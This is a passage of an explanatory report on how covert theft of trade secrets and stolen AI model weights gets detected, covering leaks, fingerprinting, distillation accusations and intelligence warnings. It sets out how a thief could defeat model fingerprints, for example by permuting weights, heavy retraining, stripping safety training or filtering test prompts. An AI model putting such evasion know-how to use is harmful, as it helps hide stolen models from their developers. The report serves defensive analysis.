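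One of the tools was a version of DoublePulsar, which gives an attacker a hidden way into a Windows computer. Almost nobody outside the NSA could have recognised it in March 2016. In April 2017, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of Equation Group tools, including DoublePulsar, which gave Symantec a sample to compare with what it had found on the attacked computers. Buckeye had been using its version for more than a year by then, so it can't have got the tool from the published collection. Its version also differed from the published one and contained code for newer releases of Windows.

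The public report came 37 months after the first known use. Outsiders can't say how long it came after any theft, because nobody has established when Buckeye got the tool or whether it was stolen. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tool from traffic it recorded during an Equation Group attack. In that case, the NSA exposed the tool by using it, and nobody broke into the agency. Symantec thought it less likely that Buckeye got the tool from a badly secured server or through a leak by an insider.

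Check Point, another security company, described a similar case in February 2021. A Chinese group called APT31 had copied a different Equation Group tool by 2014 and had been using it since at least 2015. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, caught the copy in an attack and reported the underlying Windows flaw to Microsoft, which fixed it in March 2017. An outsider had therefore seen the copy in use four years before anyone publicly traced it to the Equation Group.

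A hacking tool has to run on the target's computer, where security software may keep a copy, so a tool that its new owner uses often will probably be captured eventually. Tracing it to its original owner takes longer because researchers need a sample from that owner, and spy agencies don't share their tools. In both cases, the Shadow Brokers accidentally supplied that sample.

### Linwei Ding's pitch in Beijing

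Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, worked on the systems that link thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied text and images from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), this method helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

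| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes his first upload |
| 17 April 2023 | The head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, tells investors that Ding is its chief technology officer |
| 2 May 2023 | Ding makes the last upload of the series |
| By 30 May 2023 | Ding has founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second personal account |
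| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him about those files |
| 26 December 2023 | Ding resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and searches his records |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home |

Google's own monitoring flagged the December uploads, which came to 66 files according to The Wire China. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the investigator worried that Ding might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. Ding, who was in China, said that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case without finding the earlier uploads.

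Three weeks later Google's security staff received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing. They suspended his access, searched his network history and found the copying he had done in 2022 and 2023. They also checked footage from his building's entrance, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China. The discovery came 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last in the series, but only 35 days after the presentation.

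Google had logged the uploads when they happened, so it already had the evidence. Ding's public role at Zhisuan gave Google a reason to look. His resignation on 26 December might have prompted a closer search anyway, but the investigator had stopped short of one earlier in the month. The public accounts don't identify who sent the tip, so it is unclear whether this was outside notification or a warning from another Google employee.

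Ding showed his audience in Beijing a slide claiming that his team had developed Google's computing platform and could "replicate and upgrade" it. He did not show them the stolen files. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anybody or even opened them after uploading them. Anyone at Google who saw the slide would have known that a current employee was running a competing company, which was enough to start an investigation without any technical comparison.

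The technology would have been harder to trace. Ding's lawyers argued at trial that much of it was already public in Google's patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury rejected the claim that the documents contained no trade secrets. But if Zhisuan had built its platform and Google had only the finished product to examine, Google could have struggled to show that the technology came from the stolen documents and not from its public patents.

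Other people could have noticed sooner. Rongshu's investors heard in April 2023 that the company's technology chief had led work at Google, and nobody is known to have asked Google whether he still worked there. In August, MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that later hosted the Beijing event, asked for references. Ding named a Google vice president he had never met and, according to prosecutors, gave an email address he had set up himself. A MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address and got a helpful reply. If she had written to the real vice president, Google could have learned of Zhisuan four months earlier.

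A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the others stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence of dealings with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. Chhabria ruled that a rational jury could not have concluded from it what Ding intended while copying the files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

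On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

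On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, a November 2023 agreement gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital.

### Which covert uses come to light

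Sinovel had to put the stolen code into turbines to profit from it, and Buckeye had to run its tools on other people's computers. Both left copies of what was stolen where others could examine them for years, so discovery didn't depend on anyone watching at the right moment. A thief can use stolen records without exposing a copy. Whoever took OPM's files could act on them without giving anyone a page, and no outsider has publicly produced a page as evidence of that use.

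An outsider who obtains a copy still needs the original to compare it with. AMSC had its own code and needed about three months. Symantec had to wait for a leak and published after three years. The owner of the stolen material is usually best able to recognise it but is often the last to obtain a copy, especially if the thieves sell only in their own country or use the material only inside a locked factory. Stolen model weights pose the same problem, depending on who can query the copy.

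Ding's case is different because no product ever reached a customer. He needed investors, who want to know why a founder can do what others can't, so he told a room full of people where his knowledge came from. A state laboratory with a budget doesn't have to convince anyone. Commercial thieves who need outside money are therefore easier to detect than governments, even before they have anything to sell.

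We know about these three cases only because the covert use was discovered, so they can't show how often that happens. They do show that covert theft sometimes leaves a trace. Undetected cases probably more often involve material that the thief learns from but that never appears in its products. For example, a rival that steals a company's failed test results could avoid two years of failed experiments, and an engineer who later takes the rival's product apart would find nothing in it that belongs to the victim.

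## Stolen AI model weights: which uses could be noticed from outside

A thief who copies an AI model's weights has to keep running the copy to benefit from it, whereas a rival that steals failed test results can learn from them and throw them away. The copy produces the kind of answers the original would give, but whether outsiders see them depends on what the thief does with the model.

The table below applies the last three of the four steps to five possible uses. It omits the first because the thief is almost certain to use the weights.

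| Use of the copied weights | Does an outsider see it? | Can anyone trace it to the developer? | Does the developer hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting the files publicly | Yes, within hours or days | Yes, by comparing the files or asking the developer | Yes, because the post is public |
| Selling access to the running model | Customers see answers, but may not know whose model gives them | Only by testing the answers | Perhaps, if a customer or a tester gets suspicious |
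| Building the model into a product | Users see the product and rarely ask which model is inside | Hard, because the product limits what testers can ask | Unlikely unless somebody already suspects the seller |
| Training a derived model and releasing it | Everyone sees what looks like a new model | Often possible if the thief releases the weights, harder if only the answers are available | Probably, if somebody runs the test |
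| Running the model privately | No, apart from stray outputs | Almost never | Almost never |

### LLaMA and Miqu: weights that anyone could download

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download large files from many computers at once. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody also filed a request on Meta's own page at the code-sharing site GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent link, so outsiders did not have to work out whom to warn.

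Recognising the model was nearly as easy, since the people sharing the files said what they were and hundreds of researchers could check. *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, in The Verge, reports that one of these researchers, Matthew Di Ferrante, compared the leaked files with the official copy and found that they matched. Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were authentic or where they came from, saying only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". The clearest confirmation came on 20 March, when an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice that claimed LLaMA as Meta's property. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of one project that helped people download the model.

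The torrent may also have identified the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found a working download link among its files, apparently the personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker. He told others, and Meta shut off the link within two hours. Presser thinks Meta could find the leaker by searching its list of links for the one in the torrent. He then put his own copy of the model online, so shutting off the link did little to contain the model.

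LLaMA is a weak example of theft. Meta had given the files to outsiders, and either one of them or someone who had tricked the approval process passed them on. Senator Hawley's office (2023) published a letter in June whose signatories noted that Meta called the release a leak but argued that the company must have expected the model to spread.

Miqu's origin was harder to identify. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model, miqu-1-70b, without explanation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as the models of Mistral, a French AI company, and did unusually well on standard tests. VentureBeat quotes Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, who wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

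Quantising a model means storing its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. This changes nearly every number in the files. Mistral had not published the original, but even if outsiders had held it, a plain file comparison like Di Ferrante's would have failed. Outsiders could suspect where the model came from, but only Mistral could confirm it.

Within days of the model being posted on Hugging Face, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. If each customer's copy carried a different watermark, Mistral could have identified the customer from the leaked files, though Mensch did not say how he knew the source. Mistral apparently didn't ask Hugging Face to remove the model. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*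 reports that Mensch jokingly suggested on Hugging Face that the poster "might consider attribution".

In both cases the person with the files wanted to share them. A thief who wants an advantage over everyone else would keep them secret.

### A copy behind a service or inside a product

A thief who sells access keeps the weights on a private server, and customers see the model's answers but not the files. Unexplained access to famous models is already normal, because resellers open large numbers of accounts with AI developers and sell the use of them, often to people in countries the developers don't serve. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center, a German security institute, found that proxy access to "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with about 84% through Google's own service. A reseller that quietly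 substituted a cheaper model would produce that kind of gap.

The market in resold accounts would give a seller of stolen weights good cover. A developer that found its model's answers on an unofficial website would reasonably assume that somebody was reselling ordinary accounts. It could check by sending the website a question with unusual wording and searching its own records for that wording. If the question appeared there, the website was passing requests on. If it did not appear and the answers still matched the model, somebody might be running a copy. The developer would also need the records of cloud companies that offer its model, because a reseller can send questions through them too.

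Testers get less evidence when stolen weights run inside a product. Suppose a company uses them in software that sorts insurance claims into "pay", "refuse" and "ask a human". Each result carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information, and an honest competitor's software would return the same result for most claims, so customers would have no reason to suspect anything. American Superconductor's engineers could copy their company's stolen software out of a Sinovel turbine, but if the insurance software sends each claim to the thief's server, the customer has no copy of the model to examine.

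A thief can also train the stolen model further and release the result under a new name. If the release includes the weights, anyone with the original can compare the two. But models can be related without theft. Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2, which Meta had released openly, so a comparison with Llama 2 should have shown that the two were related, though nobody had stolen anything from Meta. When a victim's model and a suspect's model both descend from the same open model, the victim has to show that the two are more alike than their shared ancestor would explain.

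### Recognising a copy from its weights

A *model fingerprint* is a feature of a model's weights or answers that can show that another model was copied or derived from it. A useful fingerprint must survive the changes a thief might make and be absent from unrelated models.

The most direct way to identify a stolen model is to compare its weights with the original's, but a thief can easily defeat a number-by-number comparison. A model consists largely of matrices (grids of numbers), and the thief can reorder the rows of one matrix and undo the reordering in the next. The model still gives the same answers, even though almost every number has moved.

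Some properties of a matrix survive this. Take a tiny matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its *singular values*, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Here WᵀW has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), its eigenvalues are 45 and 5, and the singular values are about 6.7 and 2.2. If the thief swaps the rows of W, WᵀW does not change at all. For any reordering of rows and columns, W′ = PWQ, where P and Q are the matrices that do the reordering, and

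W′ᵀW′ = QᵀWᵀPᵀPWQ = Qᵀ(WᵀW)Q

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The right-hand side has the same eigenvalues as WᵀW, so the singular values are unchanged.

*SELF* (2025) builds a model's fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. In one experiment, an attacker retrained Llama2-7B, a small open model, to push its fingerprint away from the original. This badly damaged the model's performance before the fingerprint had moved far, and the distance stayed below 17 on the method's own scale. Trying to make the model pass for an unrelated one, Qwen2.5-7B, also greatly reduced its performance while moving the fingerprint only a little.

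That is encouraging for developers, but fine-tuning is a fairly mild change. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long continued training and structured pruning, which removes whole pieces of a model, can change weight-based features substantially. In the example, removing the first row of W leaves only (4, 5), whose only singular value is about 6.4. A thief with a large computing budget can make both kinds of change.

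When a safety-trained model refuses a request, its internal activity tends to shift in a consistent direction. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses that direction as a fingerprint. The fingerprint stayed similar after quantisation, fine-tuning and merging with other models, but attacks that break the safety training weakened it, and a thief who wants the model for cyberattacks has a practical reason to strip out its refusals. The method also requires reading the model's internal activity, which usually means having its weights.

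### Recognising a copy from its answers

Before a model is stolen, its developer can plant a marker that is detectable from the model's answers alone. In the simplest version, the developer trains the model to give a meaningless secret answer to a meaningless secret question, then later puts that question to a suspicious service. If the answer is a random string of 20 binary digits, an unrelated model has about one chance in a million of guessing it. Unlike a decoy password, the marker sends no alert when someone uses the stolen model, so the developer has to find suspicious services and test them.

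*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) presents a planted fingerprint called PROSE that responds to a whole subject, such as school mathematics or medicine. The marked models were then trained further on four other datasets using LoRA, a low-compute method that adds small matrices to a model without changing its existing weights. The fingerprint still appeared in 87% to 99% of answers in the chosen subject and never outside it. At the lowest of those rates, if answers were independent, the chance of missing the fingerprint in five answers would be 0.13⁵, or about 1 in 27,000. But LoRA changes a model less than full retraining would, so those rates may not hold if a thief retrains the whole model.

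A developer that planted no hidden marker in its model can still test whether another model's answers are too similar to its own. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that make the original model consistently prefer one word to another. Models derived from the original tend to keep these preferences, while an unrelated model should match them only about as often as expected by chance.

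Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrelated model has a 50% chance of agreeing with the original on each prompt, and a true descendant has a 75% chance. A tester uses 100 prompts and calls a suspect a descendant if it agrees on at least 65. The test then wrongly flags about 0.2% of unrelated models and misses about 1% of true descendants. With only 20 prompts, a similarly strict test requires 17 agreements and misses about 77% of true descendants. The tester therefore needs enough freedom to send many prompts.

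The assumption that unrelated models agree half the time matters just as much, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may agree more often. If they agree 60% of the time, the 100-prompt test wrongly flags about 18% of them. LLMPrint therefore sets its threshold using real models that don't descend from the original. Its evaluation covered five base models and around 700 suspects. It can work from text alone, though it works better when the suspect service also reveals the probability of each word.

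*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between false accusations and missed copies. A stricter significance level reduces false accusations, and a larger sample reduces missed copies, but neither helps if a thief has modified the model so heavily that it no longer resembles its parent. Distillation also complicates detection, because a student model trained on a teacher's answers is meant to answer like the teacher. A close match in answers alone might therefore come from distillation rather than stolen weights.

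*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a test with a firmer guarantee against false accusations. Developers train a model on examples in a random order, and later examples leave a stronger trace than earlier ones. The developer knows the order. If a suspect's text reflects the later examples more than chance would explain, the suspect's model probably descends from the developer's. An unrelated model could match that order only by luck, so the developer can calculate exactly how often that would happen. The test needs no planted secret and can use text already posted online, such as the history of a social media account.

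| Method | What the developer needs | What it needs from the suspect | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison, as in *SELF* | The original weights | The suspect's weights | Long retraining, removal of parts of the model |
| Refusal direction | The original model | Access to internal activity | Removing the safety training |
| Planted fingerprint, as in PROSE | To have planted it before the theft | Answers to chosen questions | Heavier retraining, filtered questions or answers |
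| Answer comparison, as in LLMPrint | The original model | Answers to chosen questions, many of them | Heavy modification, filtered questions or answers |
| Training order | A record of the order of training examples | Text, even text found by chance | Too little text |

Most published tests assume a fairly cooperative thief. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that researchers have mainly checked fingerprints against ordinary retraining and changes of instructions, not against an operator who is trying to hide the model. *Stemma* (2026), which compares a suspect's text with the original model's word probabilities, explicitly assumes that the operator does not detect or filter the test questions, though a thief who sells access could do both.

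### Distillation leaves records with the developer

A distiller has to query the model through the developer's own service or a cloud platform that hosts it, unless they buy the answers from somebody else. The developer already knows whose model is being copied and has to find out who is copying it, whereas a bank investigating card fraud has to find out which merchant lost the card number.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI firms of distillation attacks on its model, Claude. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, and it says the firms went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts, including one network with more than 20,000 at once.

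| Firm | Exchanges | What the questions sought | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, "censorship-safe" replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
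| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request metadata, shared infrastructure and timing that matched the firm's public product plans |

The average account had only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could reach, but Anthropic noticed a pattern across accounts. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, all concentrated on the same narrow skills. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic says it caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic detected the activity itself, although other companies that had seen the same behaviour corroborated some of the findings.

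On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms Anthropic had named, and said the firms had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. They described distillation as the core of the firms' strategy and said Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

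The agencies' advice assumes that developers have the evidence. They recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and comparing records between companies, since a distiller can spread its questions over several services. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. An altered answer might also serve as evidence of copying if the same oddity later appeared in a rival's model.

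China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on China's AI industry and that none of the six firms immediately responded to requests for comment. The three firms Anthropic accused in February had not responded either when TechInformed reported on the claims.

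There are reasons to treat the accusations with caution. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, and the company used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. The agencies say DeepSeek drew on several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions. Distillation is also common. Anthropic calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method" when a developer applies it to its own models, and Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as an extension of an older American narrative about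 stolen intellectual property.

These doubts are more about how much distillation mattered than whether it happened. Metadata that leads to named researchers is good evidence that a firm's staff were asking the questions, but the number of questions is poor evidence of how much of a finished model's ability came from the answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of Anthropic's total. The metadata also may not identify the firm that trained on the answers, because resellers collect their customers' conversations and sell the logs as training data, and a firm that buys them may never open an account.

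### When the thief keeps the model private

Every fingerprinting method requires access to the suspect model's weights, internal activity or answers. A laboratory that runs stolen weights on a closed network, with no internet connection or outside customers, exposes none of these, so the developer has nothing to test, even with better statistics. If the developer also didn't notice the files leaving, which limits on outbound traffic might have revealed, its own records won't show what the thief did afterwards.

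Some private uses of a stolen model still produce output that outsiders encounter. If intelligence analysts used the model to translate intercepted messages, nobody outside would see the translations, but phishing emails or malicious code that hackers wrote with it would reach victims' computers, as the stolen NSA tools did. Symantec could compare the NSA tools with a sample because the tools themselves were the stolen material. But a phishing email contains none of the model's weights, and 100 edited words provide very little data for a statistical test. The training-order test would work better on thousands of posts from a network of automated social media accounts.

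A positive result from testing a suspicious text would show only that the text came from the model or a descendant of it. If the developer sells access, any customer could have produced it. The developer could search its records for the passage, but the writer may have used a cloud platform or a reseller, or edited the text afterwards, and old records may be gone. A positive result would be much stronger evidence of theft if the developer had never released the model, since no customer could have used it. Somebody would still have to suspect the text and send it to the developer, the only company able to test it.

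A rival's sudden improvement is even weaker evidence of theft. The rival might have hired better researchers, found better data, bought more chips, built on an open model or distilled a competitor's. As an invented example, if 10 of 1,000 rivals have stolen weights, and 60% of thieves show an unexplained leap in ability in a given year, compared with 10% of honest rivals, then 6 thieves and 99 honest rivals show a leap. A rival that shows one therefore has about a 6% chance of being a thief. That chance falls further if thieves hide their leaps by releasing improvements slowly or keeping them in-house.

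DeepSeek's R1 caused this kind of argument. Many American commentators treated its release in early 2025 as a shock to their country's lead, and Just Security later wrote that engineering alone did not explain the firm's apparent efficiency. OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits to collect its models' answers. The leap in ability prompted suspicion, but the specific accusations were based on what developers had seen on their own services.

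None of these episodes is a confirmed covert theft of a frontier model's weights. LLaMA and Miqu reached the public through people who had received the files or obtained them through somebody's authorised access, and the accusations against the Chinese firms concern the use of models' answers, not copied files. The two leaks became known because somebody posted the weights, so they can't show how many copies, if any, thieves have taken and kept private.

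## Without visible misuse: intelligence warnings and the developer's own monitoring

For years, outsiders reported most espionage, even though a spy who keeps stolen files private gives them nothing to notice.

Verizon (2014) sorted the 2013 breaches by type of attack, so its figures can be used to compare espionage with the theft of card data from shop tills.

| How the victim found out | Espionage (302 cases) | Shop tills (197 cases) |
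|---|---|---|
| Any outsider | 85% | 99% |
| Unrelated party, such as a security researcher | 67% | Not in the top five |
| Police | 16% | 75% |
| Banks' fraud detection | Not in the top ten | 14% |
| Customers | 2% at most | 11% |

Banks and customers reported about a quarter of the till cases and almost none of the espionage cases, as expected if notification depends on visible misuse. Verizon wrote that till thefts still came to light only after criminals began using the cards, and that spies' victims had "no fraud algorithm" to alert them. But outsiders told 85% of the espionage victims, so those outsiders must have learned of the breaches from something other than misuse.

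The 85% needs some discounting. Verizon's count of espionage incidents more than tripled in a year, to 511, and Verizon attributed the rise mainly to new contributors, who included incident responders, intelligence analysts and malware researchers. Because these people look for spies' equipment for a living, their cases will include many that people like them found. The percentage also leaves out undiscovered cases, which Verizon thought were numerous. If two more thefts had stayed hidden for each of the 302, for example, outsiders would have told only 28% of all the victims.

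Outsiders also found most of the intrusions in Mandiant's early figures, though these combine espionage with crime. In 2011, outsiders found 94% of intrusions, and the median time to detection was 416 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends*. Help Net Security's *Mandiant threat report on advanced targeted attacks* gives 63% and 243 days for 2012. The external share was 69% in 2014, when the police were often the ones who notified the company, according to SC Magazine's *M-Trends report* (2015). Few companies could detect an intruder themselves in those years. By 2025, a majority of Mandiant's clients found the evidence first.

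### What the outsiders had seen

An intruder's malware usually contacts a machine the intruder controls, called a command-and-control server, to collect instructions and deliver files. Verizon found that espionage victims most often heard from researchers who had seen, for example, the victim's network communicating with a known group's server.

Suppose a researcher takes apart malware from an engineering firm and finds the address of the intruders' server in it. To learn which other networks contact the server, she needs to see its traffic. The hosting company may cooperate, the police may seize the machine, or the intruders may let a domain name lapse so that she can register it herself. Public registers then show which organisation or internet provider holds each address that contacts the server. If one belongs to a law firm, she can warn the firm without knowing what the intruders took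 or whether they have looked at it yet.

This route skips the first of the four steps, because nobody has to use the stolen data. Tracing is also much easier than it is for a bank with a defrauded card, since the address leads to the victim's own network. The US Office of Personnel Management received a warning of this general kind in March 2014, after a third party saw data leaving the agency.

Investigators can also identify victims from data on criminals' servers. Verizon describes an investigation of the Pobelka botnet, a network of infected computers that sent stolen data to a central store. After investigators examined part of the store, sixteen organisations in vital infrastructure learned that they had infections. A public checking tool then drew 500,000 people, and 23,000 of them identified themselves as victims.

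Outsiders can also see a hijacked computer attacking somebody else. In 775 of Verizon's cases, activists had broken into websites, mostly to use the servers in other attacks. Outsiders, chiefly computer emergency teams, reported nearly all of these break-ins. They saw misuse of the victims' computers, which would have occurred even if the intruders had stolen no data.

Intrusions can also come to light during an acquisition. In 2011, a busy year for mergers, Mandiant handled a record number of intrusions discovered while the victim was joining a new parent company. One buyer caught an intruder through its policy of searching every company it acquired before connecting the two networks, a check few thieves would plan for.

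All of these discoveries except the merger searches depended on equipment that outsiders could watch. Such equipment is much easier to find when attackers use it against several victims. If each victim has an independent 10% chance of discovering the server, a group that uses one server against 20 victims has an 88% chance that at least one of them finds it (1 − 0.9^20). If the group sets up a separate server for each victim, a discovery at one exposes none of the others. An ordinary espionage group with hundreds of targets may not do this, but a group that wants one AI developer's weights could easily set up a server for that developer alone.

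Some intruders avoid outgoing connections altogether. In 2011 Mandiant saw more use of "passive backdoors", programs that wait on the victim's machine until the intruder connects to them. The machine never contacts a suspicious server, so a researcher watching that server won't see it. In every case that year the intruders also used valid login details, and 46% of the compromised machines had no malware from which an investigator could extract a server address.

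### An intelligence warning, step by step

An intelligence agency with access to the thief's network can see the stolen material arrive, however carefully the thief hid the theft from the victim. But before the agency can warn the victim, it has to recognise what the material is, decide that a warning is worth the risk to its source, and find someone who is allowed to receive it.

The best-known public example concerns Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company that had about 400 million antivirus users. Antivirus software needs access to every file on a computer and sends reports back to its maker. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times story, Israeli intelligence hacked Kaspersky's corporate network in 2014. From there, officers watched Russian government hackers use the company's access to search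 computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes.

Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other documentation. The Russians are known to have obtained classified documents that an NSA employee had improperly kept on his home computer, which ran Kaspersky's software. Israel could warn the NSA without anyone seeing the documents used. The Israeli officers who had broken into Kaspersky's network were probably not looking for this theft, since Kaspersky later concluded that the intruders were mainly interested in its research on state hacking groups.

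Code names made the material easy to recognise, and the NSA could receive the evidence because it routinely handles secrets. Even so, the American government took a long time to act in public. According to the newspaper's sources, the detection happened more than two years before October 2017, but the Department of Homeland Security did not order federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's software until 13 September 2017. Officials had spent months discussing the decision, and the newspaper didn't report how much of the delay came from protecting the source. Kaspersky had discovered the Israeli intrusion in mid-2015, so by 2017 that access was probably no longer worth protecting.

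Kaspersky denied any knowledge of or involvement in Russian espionage. On 25 October it acknowledged that its software had taken source code for a suspected NSA hacking tool from a computer in the United States, according to Fortune's *Kaspersky Lab Admits It Obtained a Suspected NSA Hacking Code* (2017). Three weeks later Kaspersky Lab (2017) published its own account, which said that in autumn 2014 its software had found malware from the NSA-linked Equation Group on a user's machine. The software sent the company a compressed archive containing source code and four documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, who had the code and documents deleted within days. Kaspersky said it had shared the archive with nobody and had found no evidence that its researchers ever searched for words such as "top secret".

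The accounts agree that the software copied secret files but disagree about what happened next. Both could be partly true, because Russian intelligence could have exploited the software without Kaspersky's knowledge. Kaspersky said it had found no intruder in its network other than the one in 2015, but that is weak evidence that there were no others, because it had missed that one for months. The officials who described the operation, for their part, spoke anonymously, and the public has not seen the screenshots. Schneier, in *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools*, pointed out that The Washington Post also had the story, though the two newspapers may have relied on some of the same sources.

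Over two months, Kaspersky's software reported 121 pieces of unrelated malware on the NSA employee's computer, including a backdoor that criminals had sold on Russian forums. Somebody else could have used that backdoor to take the same files.

### Why a warning about weights would be harder

An agency that found a stolen AI model would have a terabyte of numbers with no code name to identify it. File names might help if the thief had kept them. Otherwise the agency would need to compare the numbers with the developer's original. Developers could give an agency short digital signatures of their files in advance, but these would no longer match if the thief had quantised the model. Fingerprints that survive quantisation take more work.

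The agency then has to decide whether to warn the victim. Suppose a warning would save the victim an amount B but has probability p of exposing a source worth S to the agency. If the agency gives the victim's losses and its own equal weight, it should warn when B is greater than p × S. With a source worth $500 million and a 10% risk of exposure, the warning has to save more than $50 million.

A victim can change stolen passwords, but a developer can't take back stolen weights. It can still close the hole, look for an insider, protect the next model and test suspicious services for copies. These steps help, but a warning that arrives after the copying is complete helps less than one that arrives halfway through, so an agency weighing the benefit against the risk to its source has less reason to send a late warning. The agency can reduce p by giving the developer a suspicious internet address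 to look up in its logs without saying where the address came from, but this helps only if the developer still has the logs.

Someone at the developer also has to be cleared for the secret, or receive a version with the secret parts removed, and be able to act on it. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith argues that American counterintelligence needs a new map of where sensitive technology is held. During the Cold War, the most sensitive technology was mostly in government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors, which already dealt with the intelligence agencies. A very large share of it now belongs to private companies, including AI developers.

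### What governments have said to AI developers

The US government has made its clearest promise about distillation. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Security Management, a magazine for security professionals, the White House planned to share information about such attempts with American AI companies and help the companies coordinate against them. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the administration would also work with the companies to identify the activity.

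These promises cover a kind of copying that developers can already see in their own records, though each developer may see only part of it. As these outlets describe it, the memorandum's promise doesn't include telling a developer that its weights have turned up on a foreign server.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act a day before the memorandum. Despite its name, the bill is also about extraction through a model's answers. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it would require the government to assess such attacks and publicly list those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them.

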